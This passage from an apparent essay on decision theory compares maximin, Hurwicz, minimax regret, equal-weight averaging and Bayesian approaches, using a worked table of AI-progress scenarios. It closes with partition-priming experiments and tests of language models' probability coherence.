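3. Broad pays 80, 80 and 20, which is Late with the payoffs in Fast and Plateau exchanged. By symmetry Broad ties with Late, and therefore with Early, even though Broad pays 60 points more than Early in Gradual and the same elsewhere.
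4. Prepare pays at least as much as Early in every scenario and never more than Broad. By weak dominance it ranks no lower than Early and no higher than Broad. Those two tie, so Prepare ties with both.

The same steps work for any best payoff $M$, any worst payoff $m$ and any two middle payoffs $n$ and $n'$. Writing $\sim$ for a tie and $\preceq$ for "ranks no higher than",

$$(M,n,m) \preceq (M,M,m) \sim (M,m,m) \preceq (M,n',m).$$

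Exchanging $n$ and $n'$ gives the reverse ranking, so the two options tie.

An option must therefore also rank above another if its best and worst payoffs are both higher. Prepare's best and worst payoffs are 80 and 20, and Wait's are 70 and 10. Prepare ties with an option paying 80, 20 and 20, and Wait ties with one paying 70, 10 and 10. The second of these options pays less in every scenario, so every ranking of this kind puts Prepare above Wait, although Wait does better than Prepare in two of the three scenarios.

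How much weight to give the best payoff relative to the worst remains open. Hedge has a better worst payoff than Prepare (50 against 20) but a lower best payoff (60 against 80). The Hurwicz rule ranks Hedge first if $\alpha$ is below 0.6 and Prepare first if it is above. In Maskin's statement of Milnor's theorem, a planner who also requires continuity and that rescaling the whole table make no difference must use the Hurwicz rule with some fixed $\alpha$.

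Few people planning for AI would be content with a rule that disregards every payoff between the best and the worst. With 20 scenarios, 18 of an option's payoffs could fall to the level of its worst one without lowering its ranking. Pettigrew finds it remarkable that such plausible-looking axioms are so restrictive, and he concludes that Hurwicz's focus is too narrow. His follow-up, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), orders each option's payoffs from worst to best and puts a weight on every rank. By Hurwicz's theorem, such a rule can ignore copies only if all the weight is on the best and worst payoffs. Mosquera and colleagues note that leximin, which breaks ties in maximin by comparing the next-worst payoffs, also fails to ignore copies. Early and Late tie under leximin when there are two scenarios, but after the split their next-worst payoffs are 20 and 80, so Late wins. Pettigrew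 and Gustafsson both found that a slightly stronger dominance requirement makes the axioms contradictory, which is the basis of Gustafsson's impossibility theorem.

### How minimax regret keeps the middle payoffs

Minimax regret satisfies column duplication and symmetry, yet payoffs between the best and worst can determine how it ranks options. Hurwicz's result doesn't apply to it because its ranking depends on the menu, the list of options being compared.

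If the menu contains only Early, Prepare and Broad, the best available payoffs are 80 in Fast, 80 in Gradual and 20 in Plateau.

| Option | Fast | Gradual | Plateau | Largest regret without Late | Largest regret with Late |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 80 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Prepare | 80 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Broad | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Late | 20 | 80 | 80 | – | 60 |

Without Late, the other three options' payoffs differ only in Gradual, and minimax regret ranks Broad first, Prepare second and Early last. Adding Late raises the best payoff in Plateau from 20 to 80. Early, Prepare and Broad then each fall 60 points short of the best payoff there, and Late falls 60 short in Fast, so all four options tie.

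Pettigrew shows that Early and Broad each tie with Late, infers that they tie with each other, and then applies that tie whatever options are available. Under minimax regret, however, Early and Broad tie only when Late is also an option. A planner who isn't considering Late has no reason to accept the tie and can still prefer Broad. Whether an option that nobody chooses should matter this much is a separate question, and critics see its influence as the rule's main drawback.

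The original AI table shows a milder version of the same freedom. Hedge's payoffs are 60, 60 and 50. It has its largest regret in two scenarios, one of which is Fast. Hedge gets 60 there, its own best payoff, but has regret because Prepare gets 80. A rule that used only each option's own best and worst payoffs could not make that comparison.

### Axioms that single out minimax regret

Milnor weakened row adjunction to produce a set of axioms for minimax regret. In the weaker version, adding an option must not change the ranking of the existing options unless the new option is the sole best in some scenario. Late falls under this exception because no other option has a payoff as high as its 80 in Plateau. Minimax regret meets the weaker requirement because a new option that never exceeds the best existing payoff in any scenario leaves the regret of every existing option unchanged.

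Puppe and Schlag extend Milnor's characterisation to cases where different outcomes are possible in different scenarios. They assume ordering, symmetry, domination, continuity, convexity and column duplication, and add the weaker form of row adjunction. They find little intuitive appeal in column linearity and, following Chernoff, replace it with an independence axiom. This axiom applies when the planner's choice takes effect only with some fixed probability, and the outcome otherwise depends only on the scenario. Since the planner cannot influence what happens when the choice has no effect, by independence it should not change how the options rank. Puppe and Schlag prove that minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies all these axioms, provided the payoffs possible in different scenarios overlap.

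The proof turns the problem into one about maximin. It first blends every option with a middling payoff possible in every scenario, until all the payoffs fit within a range the scenarios share. It then blends in another payoff for each scenario, chosen to make the best payoff the same in every scenario. Independence guarantees that neither step changes the ranking. For the AI table, adding 20 to every payoff in Gradual and 10 to every payoff in Plateau has the same effect.

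| Option | Fast | Gradual, plus 20 | Plateau, plus 10 | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepare | 80 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Hedge | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait | 10 | 75 | 80 | 10 |

The best payoff in every column is now 80, so an option's regret in any scenario is 80 minus its payoff there. Its largest regret is therefore 80 minus its lowest payoff. The lowest payoffs of 30, 60 and 10 give the earlier regrets of 50, 20 and 70.

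From here Puppe and Schlag can follow Milnor's proof for maximin. An option whose payoffs never exceed 80 is never the sole best, so the weaker form of row adjunction lets them add as many such options as the argument needs. With those extra rows, symmetry shows that the order of an option's payoffs does not matter. Domination and column duplication then show that only the best and worst payoffs matter, much as in Hurwicz's result. That result does not hold for minimax regret on the original payoffs, but it does once the columns have equal maxima.

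Convexity also makes the best payoff irrelevant. In a levelled table, an option with payoffs of 20, 20 and 80 ties by symmetry with one whose payoffs are 20, 80 and 20. A coin toss between them has average payoffs of 20, 50 and 50, and by convexity it ranks at least as high as either option. So when the worst payoff is 20, a best payoff of 80 is no better than one of 50. Repeating the step lowers the best payoff to 35, then 27.5, and ever closer to 20. By continuity, the original option is therefore no better than a guaranteed 20. Only the lowest payoff in the levelled table affects the ranking, and it corresponds to the largest regret in the original table.

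The overlap condition is easy to check. It requires two payoff levels such that every scenario has a possible outcome at or below the lower level and another at or above the higher one. Levels of 50 and 60 work for the AI table. The condition also holds in a business example from Puppe and Schlag. A firm with a unit cost of 1 must set a whole-number price without knowing its rival's, and the only customer will pay up to 4. Maximin ranks prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally, since each might earn nothing. Minimax regret selects 3, whose largest regret is one half, compared with 1 for prices of 2 and 4.

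Overlap can fail when one scenario is far worse than the rest. Symmetry works by exchanging payoffs between scenarios, which is impossible if the only payoffs are 0 and 1 in a bad scenario and 10, 20 and 25 in a good one. Puppe and Schlag show that a rule may then ignore either the bad scenarios or the good ones and still satisfy every axiom. An AI planner would face this problem with a catastrophe whose best possible outcome is worse than the worst outcome in any other scenario. Minimax regret would satisfy the axioms, but so would a rule that ignored the catastrophe, so the planner would need some further reason to take it into account.

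Other axioms also lead to minimax regret. Economist Jörg Stoye's 2007 paper *Statistical Decisions under Ambiguity* derives the rule without a separate column-duplication axiom. According to Puppe and Schlag, his symmetry condition partly replaces that axiom because it lets a planner group states with the same outcomes. It relies on overlapping payoffs too.

Takashi Hayashi's 2006 axioms lead to a broader rule, which minimises the largest expected regret across a set of probability distributions. The rule is minimax regret if the set contains every possible distribution, and expected utility if it contains only one. Equal-weight averaging is the case where that one distribution is uniform. On this view, a planner who uses equal weights has ruled out every other distribution without any information to justify doing so.

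### Copies and other ways of redrawing the list

Under column duplication, two planners who list the same distinct columns must reach the same verdict, even if they repeat those columns a different number of times. The axiom doesn't apply if one list contains a column that the other lacks. This is why merging Gradual and Plateau, which creates a new column, can change the minimax regret choice.

This is much less than the arguments about ignorance might suggest. Arrow, Hurwicz and Binmore all doubt that a planner can know the right list of states, and a planner who shares that doubt should also worry about missing scenarios. Suppose the AI table omits a future in which half-measures fail badly, with payoffs of 70 for Prepare, 10 for Hedge and 40 for Wait. Adding it raises Hedge's largest regret from 20 to 60, so minimax regret switches from Hedge to Prepare, whose largest regret is still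 50. Copying the other three scenarios any number of times would not have revealed the omission.

Whether two scenarios are copies also depends on the options available. The chip-shortage and lost-confidence versions of Plateau are copies as long as the government is choosing among Prepare, Hedge and Wait. If it also considers subsidising chip factories, that option will probably do better in one version than in the other, and the planner must then treat them as different scenarios.

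Planners can also divide the future by different questions. One might sort AI futures by the speed of progress and another by whether one actor or many control the technology. The Centre for Future Generations combines these two questions. Neither list simply subdivides the other's scenarios, so column duplication cannot reconcile them directly. The planners can instead combine three speeds and two patterns of control into six scenarios and score every option in each. If control makes no difference to any payoff, three of the six columns are copies, and the planners can delete them without affecting minimax regret. If control does make a difference, the planner who sorted by speed alone had already averaged over it or left it out.

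## The case for equal weights over carefully chosen scenarios

Defenders of equal weights can accept that the list of scenarios affects the result and still argue that a planner should choose the list carefully, then weight the scenarios equally if she has no reason to expect one more than another. They hold that consistency requires equal weights in that case, and several proofs support this claim. Philosophers' proposals for choosing the list have been less successful.

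### Axioms that force equal weights

Milnor's theorem derives equal weights from the axioms of ordering, symmetry, domination, row adjunction and column linearity. The AI table shows how these axioms work together. Prepare yields 80, 50 and 20, and an invented option called Steady yields 50 in every scenario, so both rows add up to 150.

1. By column linearity, the planner can subtract any amount from a whole column. Taking 50 from Fast, 50 from Gradual and 20 from Plateau leaves Prepare with 30, 0 and 0, and Steady with 0, 0 and 30.
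2. Exchanging Fast and Plateau turns each row into the other, so by symmetry the two options tie.
3. By row adjunction, they still tie when other options are on the list.

With one more exchange, the same method shows that Hedge ties with an option that yields 170/3, about 56.7, in every scenario. A sure 56.7 beats a sure 50 by domination, so Hedge beats Prepare. The method shows that any two rows with equal totals tie, so only the totals matter.

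A defender of equal weights must give up column duplication, but can argue that splitting Plateau ought to affect the ranking. If each version of Plateau is as plausible as Fast, then a halt in progress is more plausible than Fast, and a rule that gave the second version no weight would not reflect this.

Chernoff reached the same rule with a weaker assumption about the list of options. As Maskin restates the theorem, an option chosen from a long list must still be chosen from any shorter list that contains it. If a chosen option is no longer chosen after the list grows, at least one of the new options must be chosen. Chernoff combines these conditions with symmetry, column linearity, convexity and two dominance requirements. So a planner who finds row adjunction too strict may still end up with equal weights. Minimax regret violates the condition about shorter lists. In the earlier table,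 it ties Early, Prepare, Broad and Late, but if the planner removes Late, it picks only Broad.

In place of column linearity, Maskin requires that adding scenarios in which all the options do equally well should not affect the choice. Together with ordering, row adjunction, continuity, symmetry and a ban on dominated options, this makes each option's score a sum with one term per scenario, all calculated by the same formula. His proof also uses the requirement that rescaling the whole table should not affect the choice, which leaves the plain total as the only possible score.

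### Sinn's rotated lotteries

Sinn wanted a proof with simpler premises. Chernoff and Milnor both assume that the payoffs already measure how a person values gambles, and critics had found their axioms technical and unintuitive. Sinn uses only two axioms, ordering and independence. Independence means that if two prizes are equally good, swapping one for the other in a lottery with known odds leaves the lottery equally good.

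He also assumes that the description of each result includes everything the person cares about. A driver with no idea whether an accident or a safe trip is more likely would still rather receive $800 after an accident, because the $800 doesn't account for the $1,000 of damage the accident causes. Once the results include the damage, the driver has no reason to care which result goes with which event.

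Sinn's argument can be applied to Prepare using three tickets. Ticket A has the same payoffs as Prepare. Ticket B has A's payoffs moved one scenario to the right, with the last one returning to the front. Ticket C has B's payoffs moved in the same way.

| Ticket | Fast | Gradual | Plateau |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 80 |

1. The three tickets offer the same prizes in different scenarios. A planner who preferred one of them would reveal that she thought some scenarios more likely than others. A completely ignorant planner has no such opinion, so the tickets are equally good.
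2. Imagine a machine with three equally likely outcomes that hands out ticket A on every outcome. It is worth exactly as much as ticket A.
3. Replace A with B on one outcome and with C on another. By independence, neither replacement changes the machine's value.
4. In every scenario, exactly one of the three tickets pays 80. If the unknown probabilities of the scenarios are $p_F$, $p_G$ and $p_P$, the machine's chance of paying 80 is

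$$\tfrac{1}{3}p_F+\tfrac{1}{3}p_G+\tfrac{1}{3}p_P=\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The chances of 50 and 20 are also one third each. Prepare is therefore exactly as good as a gamble that pays 80, 50 or 20 with known, equal odds. The unknown probabilities cancel because they add up to 1. The same argument with $n$ tickets gives each of $n$ scenarios a weight of $1/n$. Sinn does not need to assume any particular way of valuing a gamble with known odds. If a person values it by its average payoff, Prepare is worth 50.

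Someone who uses maximin or minimax regret will reject the third step. Each ticket has a worst payoff of 20, but the machine with all three tickets has an expected payoff of 50 in every scenario, so maximin ranks the machine higher. Minimax regret does too, because when the tickets and the machine are all available, each ticket has a largest regret of 60 and the machine has one of 30. Under both rules, the machine is better because it hedges against not knowing the scenario, whereas independence implies that a mixture of equally good tickets can't be better than the tickets themselves.

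Sinn defends his view with a betting game adapted from Daniel Ellsberg. A player names a colour, draws a ball from an urn of black and white balls, and wins $100 if the colours match. People usually pay more to play when they know that half the balls are black than when they know nothing about the mix. Howard Raiffa replied that a player could let a fair coin choose the colour, which makes the chance of winning one half whatever the mix. Yet players typically say that the coin adds nothing to the value of the game with the unknown mix. If so, they should value that game as highly as the one with known odds. Sinn concludes that they made a mistake, and reports that they usually agree once the experimenter explains it. This is a reasonable argument against paying extra for known odds, but the game has only two colours, and nobody disputes how to list them.

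Williamson (2018) gives another argument for equal probabilities, which is that they minimise the worst-case expected loss. Suppose a planner loses more the less probability she gave to the scenario that occurs. Her worst case is then the scenario with the smallest probability, and equal probabilities make that smallest probability as large as possible. It is one third with three scenarios and one quarter with four, so this argument also starts from a list that someone has already chosen.

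### D'Alembert's coin and Savage's urn

Suppose you toss a coin twice and want the chance of two tails. Equal weights give one half if the cases are "two tails" and "anything else", but one quarter, the correct answer, if the cases are the four possible sequences.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert made a subtler version of the mistake when he calculated the chance of at least one head in two throws of a coin. A head on the first throw makes the second unnecessary, so he counted three cases: heads, tails then heads, and tails then tails. Two of the three contain a head, so he answered two thirds, but the correct answer is three quarters.

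Savage's example is harder because there is no agreed answer. You draw two balls from an urn that holds two white balls, two black balls, or one of each. If you give those three possibilities equal weight, the chance of drawing one of each colour is one third. If you also distinguish white then black from black then white, there are four equally weighted cases and the chance is one half.

Sinn replies that d'Alembert should have drawn a probability tree. The first throw splits into heads and tails, with a probability of one half each. Only the tails branch splits again, so its two outcomes get a quarter each, and the chance of at least one head is three quarters. Sinn adds that one third each was right for d'Alembert if he saw no reason to think any of his three cases more plausible than the others, but the tree would have given him such a reason.

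The general rule is to share the probability equally among the branches at each fork, then multiply along the path to each final scenario. Sinn derives this rule from the same two axioms. His proof allows anything to be a prize, so a whole branch of the tree can serve as one. He derives the equal shares at the lowest forks first, then uses independence to insert the results at the forks above. In his example, 17 final states receive weights from 1/27 to 1/6.

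For Savage's urn, Sinn adds a fork for the choice of list. If you have no reason to prefer either list, each gets half the probability, and the chance of drawing one of each colour is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{5}{12}.$$

This settles the conflict between those two lists but not the choice of which lists to include. Someone could add a third list with only two cases, "same colour" and "different colours", which again gives one half. Averaging the three lists with equal weights then gives 4/9. The answer now depends on how many lists you think of, much as it once depended on the number of cases.

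An example in *Rival formalizations of a decision problem*, an online discussion, shows how merging scenarios can change which option is better under equal weights. The decision theorist Martin Peterson imagines a photographer in America who hears that an actress will appear in Paris, Los Angeles or New York. Staying in America earns nothing if she appears in Paris and $10,000 otherwise. Flying to Paris earns $5,000 if she is there and $6,000 otherwise. If the three cities are equally likely, staying is better. If the photographer merges the two American cities, because their payoffs are identical, and gives Paris and America equal weight, flying is better.

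Several commenters answered that the merger discards information. Someone who knows that "America" covers two of the three cities has a reason not to treat it as equal to Paris. On this view, the photographer should assign weights to the separate cities and add them when merging, which gives Paris one third in either table. This is good practice for AI scenarios too, because an analyst who keeps the original weights can later split or merge copies without changing any average. But it doesn't tell the analyst which division to start from, and another commenter asked what happens if someone divides Paris into two districts.

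### Trees for the AI table

The tree rule solves one of the problems that splitting causes. Suppose the analyst splits Fast by whether one company leads or many compete, which doesn't affect any payoff. On a flat list of four scenarios, the two Fast scenarios would together get half the weight, and Prepare would tie with Hedge. On a tree, the new fork divides Fast's third into two sixths, so every average stays the same.

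The tree can still take several shapes. An analyst could begin with a yes-or-no question and then divide the "no" branch, instead of using a three-way fork.

| First fork | Fast | Gradual | Plateau | Prepare, average | Hedge, average | Wait, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three speeds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50 | 56.7 | 45 |
| Fast or not | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 36.25 |
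| Gradual or not | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 50 | 57.5 | 47.5 |
| Plateau or not | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 42.5 | 55 | 51.25 |

A government worried about rapid progress might naturally start by asking "fast or not", and giving the two answers equal weight is enough to make Prepare tie with Hedge. If "not fast" is then split equally into two kinds of Gradual and one Plateau, Gradual gets a third of the total weight and Plateau a sixth, and Prepare moves ahead with an average of 60 against 58.3 for Hedge.

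If the analyst asks every question on every branch, the order of the questions doesn't affect the weights. The six combinations of speed and control, for example, each get a sixth of the weight whichever question comes first. The weights still depend on which questions the analyst asks and how many answers each one has.

### Finding a privileged list

Gustafsson considers a rule on which two states are different if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Looking only at the available options would be simpler and would amount to deleting copies before averaging, but the weights would then depend on which options are available. If the government adds a subsidy for chip factories to its options, the two versions of Plateau are no longer copies, so Plateau counts as two scenarios and gets half the weight. Wait's average rises from 45 to 51.25 and Prepare's falls from 50 to 42.5,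 so adding the subsidy reverses their order.

Gustafsson avoids this by referring to possible options, whether or not anybody is considering them. He acknowledges that the number of states would then probably become enormous. Almost any detail would matter to some possible option, even life on Mars, since somebody could bet on it. An AI planner can't count these states, let alone weight them equally. Gustafsson also rejects giving equal probability to each distinct outcome of an option. Early's outcomes are 80, 20 and 20, and Broad's are 80, 80 and 20. Each has the same two distinct outcomes, 80 and 20, so the options would tie, although Broad is never worse and is better in Gradual.

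Another proposal, from Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), is to assign equal probabilities to the possibilities that explain the others. In one example, somebody draws a red, blue or green marble, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. Treating the lamp's two states as equally likely gives "on" a probability of one half, while treating the three colors as equally likely gives one third. One third is the better answer because the marble's color determines the state of the lamp.

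We can also use this principle to choose between two ways of measuring the same thing. Huemer considers a 100-mile drive that takes between one and two hours. The chance that it takes less than an hour and a half is one half if every duration is equally likely, but two thirds if every average speed is equally likely. Huemer chooses speed because it causes the duration. AI forecasts raise the same problem. Suppose a milestone is between 10 and 20 years away at a constant pace of progress. The chance that it arrives within 15 years is one half with equal weight on each year, but two thirds with equal weight on each possible pace, which Huemer's principle favours.

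But the pace of AI progress depends on several causes, and the planner needs a theory of how they combine. Suppose it depends on whether chip supply keeps growing and whether researchers find better training methods, with all four combinations equally likely. If fast progress requires both and a plateau requires neither, Fast and Plateau each get a quarter of the probability, Gradual gets half, and Hedge has the highest average. If either one is enough for fast progress, Fast gets three quarters and Plateau one quarter, so Prepare averages 65 and Hedge 57.5. The result therefore depends on the causal theory, and experts disagree about which one is right. Causation can also run in both directions, since investment speeds up progress and progress attracts investment.

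Huemer accepts that people often don't know the most basic level of explanation. He suggests using the most basic level they know of and revising the probabilities if they discover a deeper one. When the levels are in dispute, he would first divide the probability equally among the competing theories. For AI, this would mean listing theories of progress, which people could also split or merge.

Smithson (2017), in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, shows that we often can't use explanation to choose between lists of possibilities at the same level. In one example, laws of nature might be deterministic, probabilistic or "Humean", meaning mere summaries of what happens. Equal weighting gives the Humean view one third on this list, but one half on a list of "Humean" and "non-Humean". The choice between a three-way split of speeds and "fast or not" has the same structure,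 and neither list explains the other.

Smithson therefore tries adding a symmetry test on the defender's behalf. Each item on the list should either be as specific as the level of description allows or contain the same number of those most specific items as every other item. The 52 playing cards pass, and so do the four suits, which have 13 cards each. A list of "three of clubs" and "any other card" fails, because the second item covers 51 cards. Huemer's own card example shows why a tree needs such a test. If the tree first divides cards into threes, fours and all others, then divides each group into clubs and non-clubs, equal shares at each fork give the four of clubs a probability of 1/6, while nearly everyone would say 1/52.

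The test works for cards because a deck has a fixed number of them, but AI progress has no fixed number of scenarios. "Not fast" contains two of the three scenarios in the AI table only because somebody distinguished two kinds of slower progress and one kind of fast progress. Smithson found that his test also requires the possibilities to vary uniformly along some common scale, and he could find no list of the types of law that met this condition. An AI planner could meet it for the pace of progress alone, but probably not for a list that also includes wars, regulation and control by a single company.

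A defender can instead insist that equal weights apply only when the evidence supports each scenario equally. In 2010 the philosopher Roger White argued that the usual counterexamples overlook this condition. His reasoning can be applied to the AI table. If the evidence supports Fast and Plateau equally, and also supports Fast and the chip-shortage version of Plateau equally, then it supports Plateau no more than it supports the chip-shortage version alone, which can't be right if the other version has any support. So at least one of the claims of equal support was false before anyone turned it into probabilities.

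This places the problem in the planner's description of her evidence rather than in the rule. *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that White's defence fails. One difficulty is that a person may have no more reason to expect one thing than another without having equally strong reasons for both. For example, evidence about chip shortages comes from factories and trade policy, while evidence about better training methods comes from research, and there may be no common measure of the two. Huemer would reply that having no more reason either way is the same as having equal reason, though he grants that this treats reasons as a quantity.

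*How to be indifferent* (Liu, 2024) offers separate defences for people who think that evidence always fixes a single rational set of probabilities and people who think that it sometimes leaves a choice. If it can leave a choice, two planners with different lists might both be reasonable, which makes equal weights easier to defend but less useful for settling their disagreement. *Principles of Indifference* (Eva, 2019) describes attempts to use ranges of probability instead of single values. If a planner's range for Fast ran from one third to one half, and she divided the rest evenly between Gradual and Plateau, Hedge would do at least as well as Prepare across the whole range.

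A planner who finds the 2026 survey or Todd's scoring of past forecasts informative will seldom have a list of AI scenarios that the evidence supports equally.

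## The case for giving probabilities to events instead of weights to scenarios

A planner with evidence about the pace of AI progress can use it to set the weights. Bayesians recommend this for every decision. They express beliefs as probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected payoff. They accept averaging but object to weighting the scenarios equally. Probabilities belong to events, such as AI progress speeding up by 2030, and an event doesn't become more likely when an analyst splits it into three scenarios.

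### Splitting and merging events

Suppose a planner gives Fast, Gradual and Plateau a probability of 1/3 each, then lists Fast as three variants with identical payoffs. The variants are parts of Fast, so their probabilities must add up to 1/3. If each gets 1/9, Fast contributes the same amount to Prepare's expected payoff as before:

$$\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot 80+\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot 80+\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot 80=\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 80.$$

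The expected payoffs remain 50 for Prepare, 56.7 for Hedge and 45 for Wait. Equal weights over the same five columns would put Prepare first. The variants don't need equal shares, because probabilities of 1/6, 1/9 and 1/18 also add up to 1/3 and give the same expected payoffs.

If the variants are near-copies within $e$ of the original, no expected payoff changes by more than $e/3$. Hedge leads Prepare by 6.7 points, so it stays ahead as long as $e$ is below 10.

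Event probabilities also protect against the effects of merging scenarios. If the planner merges Gradual and Plateau, the new scenario has a probability of 2/3 and its payoffs are the averages of the old ones, so every option's expected payoff again stays the same. Minimax regret lacks this protection, and the same merge cut Prepare's largest regret from 50 to 27.5. The planner does have to carry the probabilities from the old table to the new one. Sinn's tree rule also keeps a branch's total fixed, but it sets the shares without using evidence.

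### Noticing something new

A planner can use Bayes' rule to revise her probabilities when she learns whether a listed event has happened, but not when she adds an event to the list. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for additions in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. It keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities when new ones are added, just as ordinary updating keeps the ratios between those that remain when some are ruled out.

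Suppose the planner notices the chip-shortage and lost-confidence versions of Plateau. Plateau is still as likely as Fast, and the two versions share its probability of 1/3. The rule doesn't determine how they divide it, but the division makes no difference as long as the versions are copies.

A wholly new scenario is harder, because its probability must come from the others. Dominitz and Manski point out that this makes Bayesian credibility a poor guide for choosing between lists of states. For example, the AI table omitted a future in which half-measures fail badly and the payoffs are 70 for Prepare, 10 for Hedge and 40 for Wait. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine the probability of this new scenario, and the planner's choice depends on it. If the planner gives it 10%, the rule leaves the other three scenarios with 30% each, and Prepare and Hedge tie at an expected payoff of 52. Above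 10%, Prepare is ahead.

Requiring the ratios to stay the same may also be too strict. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that rationality does not generally require it. A planner who had pictured a plateau only as a loss of investor confidence might realise that chips could also run short, and reasonably conclude that she had underestimated the chance of a plateau.

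### Stated probabilities follow the list

The main difficulty with the Bayesian approach is practical. When analysts ask people for probabilities, the answers depend on which scenarios are listed.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, examined a common procedure in which an analyst lists non-overlapping events and an expert gives a probability for each. In five studies, they found that people's answers lean towards an equal split across whatever events are listed. Two studies showed this for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. Two more showed that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, and the last found it among top experts in decision analysis. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from an equal split and adjust too little. Other explanations, such as lists reminding people of things they had forgotten,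 could not fully account for the results.

*Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2007) describes one of the tests of knowledge, in which business students at Duke University judged how likely it was that recent graduates' salaries fell in various ranges. How finely the researchers divided the ranges strongly affected the students' answers about Harvard Law graduates, but had much less effect on their answers about Duke's own business graduates. It isn't obvious which case an AI forecast resembles, because AI experts know their field but have no record of past outcomes comparable to the salaries of last year's class.

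Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, changed only the wording of a question. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two cases, yes and no, each with an equal share of one half. Asking for the probability that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven cases, one for each day, each with an equal share of one seventh. Among 94 people who answered three such questions, 49% of those given the wording that suggests the full list of cases answered with the equal share for that list, compared with 19% of those given the yes-or-no wording.

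To check whether the full-list wording just lowers people's answers, Fox and Rottenstreich also tested an event whose equal share it raises. Five of the seven days are weekdays, and 42 people judged the probability that the warmest day would be a weekday. Their mean answer was 72% with the full-list wording and 61% with the yes-or-no wording. In another experiment, 73 people read part of a job applicant's recommendation letter, which gave them some evidence. The median probability of an offer was still 23% with one wording and 40% with the other.

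Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated these experiments with 603 Americans. Each person saw one type of wording throughout.

| Event | Equal share, yes-or-no | Equal share, full list | Median answer, yes-or-no | Median answer, full list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 14% | 23.75% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% | 14% | 20% | 15% |
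| IBM's shares rise most of 30 | 50% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| The applicant gets an offer | 50% | 10% | 70% | 50% |

Every median moved in the predicted direction, but the difference for IBM was too small to count as evidence, and the lacrosse result passed one statistical test and failed another. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, but FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

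The clearest failure to replicate was in people's choices. In 2003, 144 people chose between a sure $10 and a bet that paid $50 if one company's shares rose more than any other's in the Dow Jones index. With the yes-or-no wording 23% took the bet, and with the full-list wording 11% did. In Ding and Feldman's replication the figures were 21% and 24%, a small difference in the opposite direction. Some of the original participants were paid according to their choices and Ding and Feldman's were not, which may matter. So the evidence that lists distort what people do is much weaker than the evidence that they distort the probabilities people state. But distorted probabilities are still a problem for an analyst who collects them and calculates the choice from them.

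A simple formula makes the size of the bias easier to see. Suppose a stated probability mixes a person's belief with an equal share of a list of $n$ events:

$$\text{stated} = (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{belief}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. If the pull is the same for both wordings, $\lambda$ is the gap between the mean answers divided by the gap between the equal shares. In the replication, the mean probability of a job offer was 59.9% with one wording and 47.5% with the other, while the equal shares were 40 points apart, so $\lambda$ was about 31%. The same calculation gives 47% for the weekday question, 15% for Sunday, 8% for lacrosse and 4% for IBM, so no single correction would suit them all.

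### Ahn and Ergin's model

Ahn and Ergin built a theory of choice for people whose judgments depend on how the options are described. A health insurance plan might cover "surgery", or "laminotomy" and "other surgeries" on the same terms. The two contracts are equivalent, yet a customer may pay more for the second because it brings a particular operation to mind.

In the model, a person attaches a weight $\nu(E)$ to every event $E$. Shown a list $E_1,\ldots,E_n$, she judges the probability of $E_i$ to be

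$$\frac{\nu(E_i)}{\sum_j \nu(E_j)}$$

and picks the option with the highest expected payoff. If the weight of an event always equals the sum of the weights of its parts, she is a Bayesian and the list doesn't matter. If every event has the same weight, she is using equal-weight averaging. Real people seem to fall in between.

Suppose an analyst gives Fast, Gradual and Plateau a weight of 1 each, then splits Plateau into two versions and gives each 0.75. Plateau's total probability rises from 33% to 43%. Prepare's expected payoff falls from 50 to 45.7 and Wait's rises from 45 to 48.6, so Wait now ranks above Prepare. Hedge still has the highest expected payoff, at 55.7.

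Ahn and Ergin also consider people who see several lists in turn. An analyst who has mentioned chip shortages can't make an expert forget them, so the expert's later answers may reflect the finest division seen so far. Ahn and Ergin quote the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who called the principle that descriptions should not matter "normatively unassailable but practically unachievable", since nobody can think of every relevant way to divide an event.

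### Language models as forecasters

Recent tests suggest that using a language model's probabilities instead of people's, which may depend on the list, would replace one set of inconsistencies with another. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They asked separately about each label in 160 classification problems where exactly one of three labels applies. For Qwen, they used the probability it gave to "yes" as its next word. The three probabilities should add up to 1, but on average Jev's added up to 1.14 and Qwen's to 0.71.

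People usually give an event a higher probability when a question spells out its parts. Both models did the opposite, giving "B or C" a probability 0.05 to 0.06 lower than "not A". So an analyst can't assume corrections designed for people will work on models. Li and colleagues also offered all three labels in one multiple-choice question, which forced Jev's probabilities to add up to 1. Those probabilities differed from its separate answers by 0.09 on average, so forcing the total hides the inconsistency without removing it.

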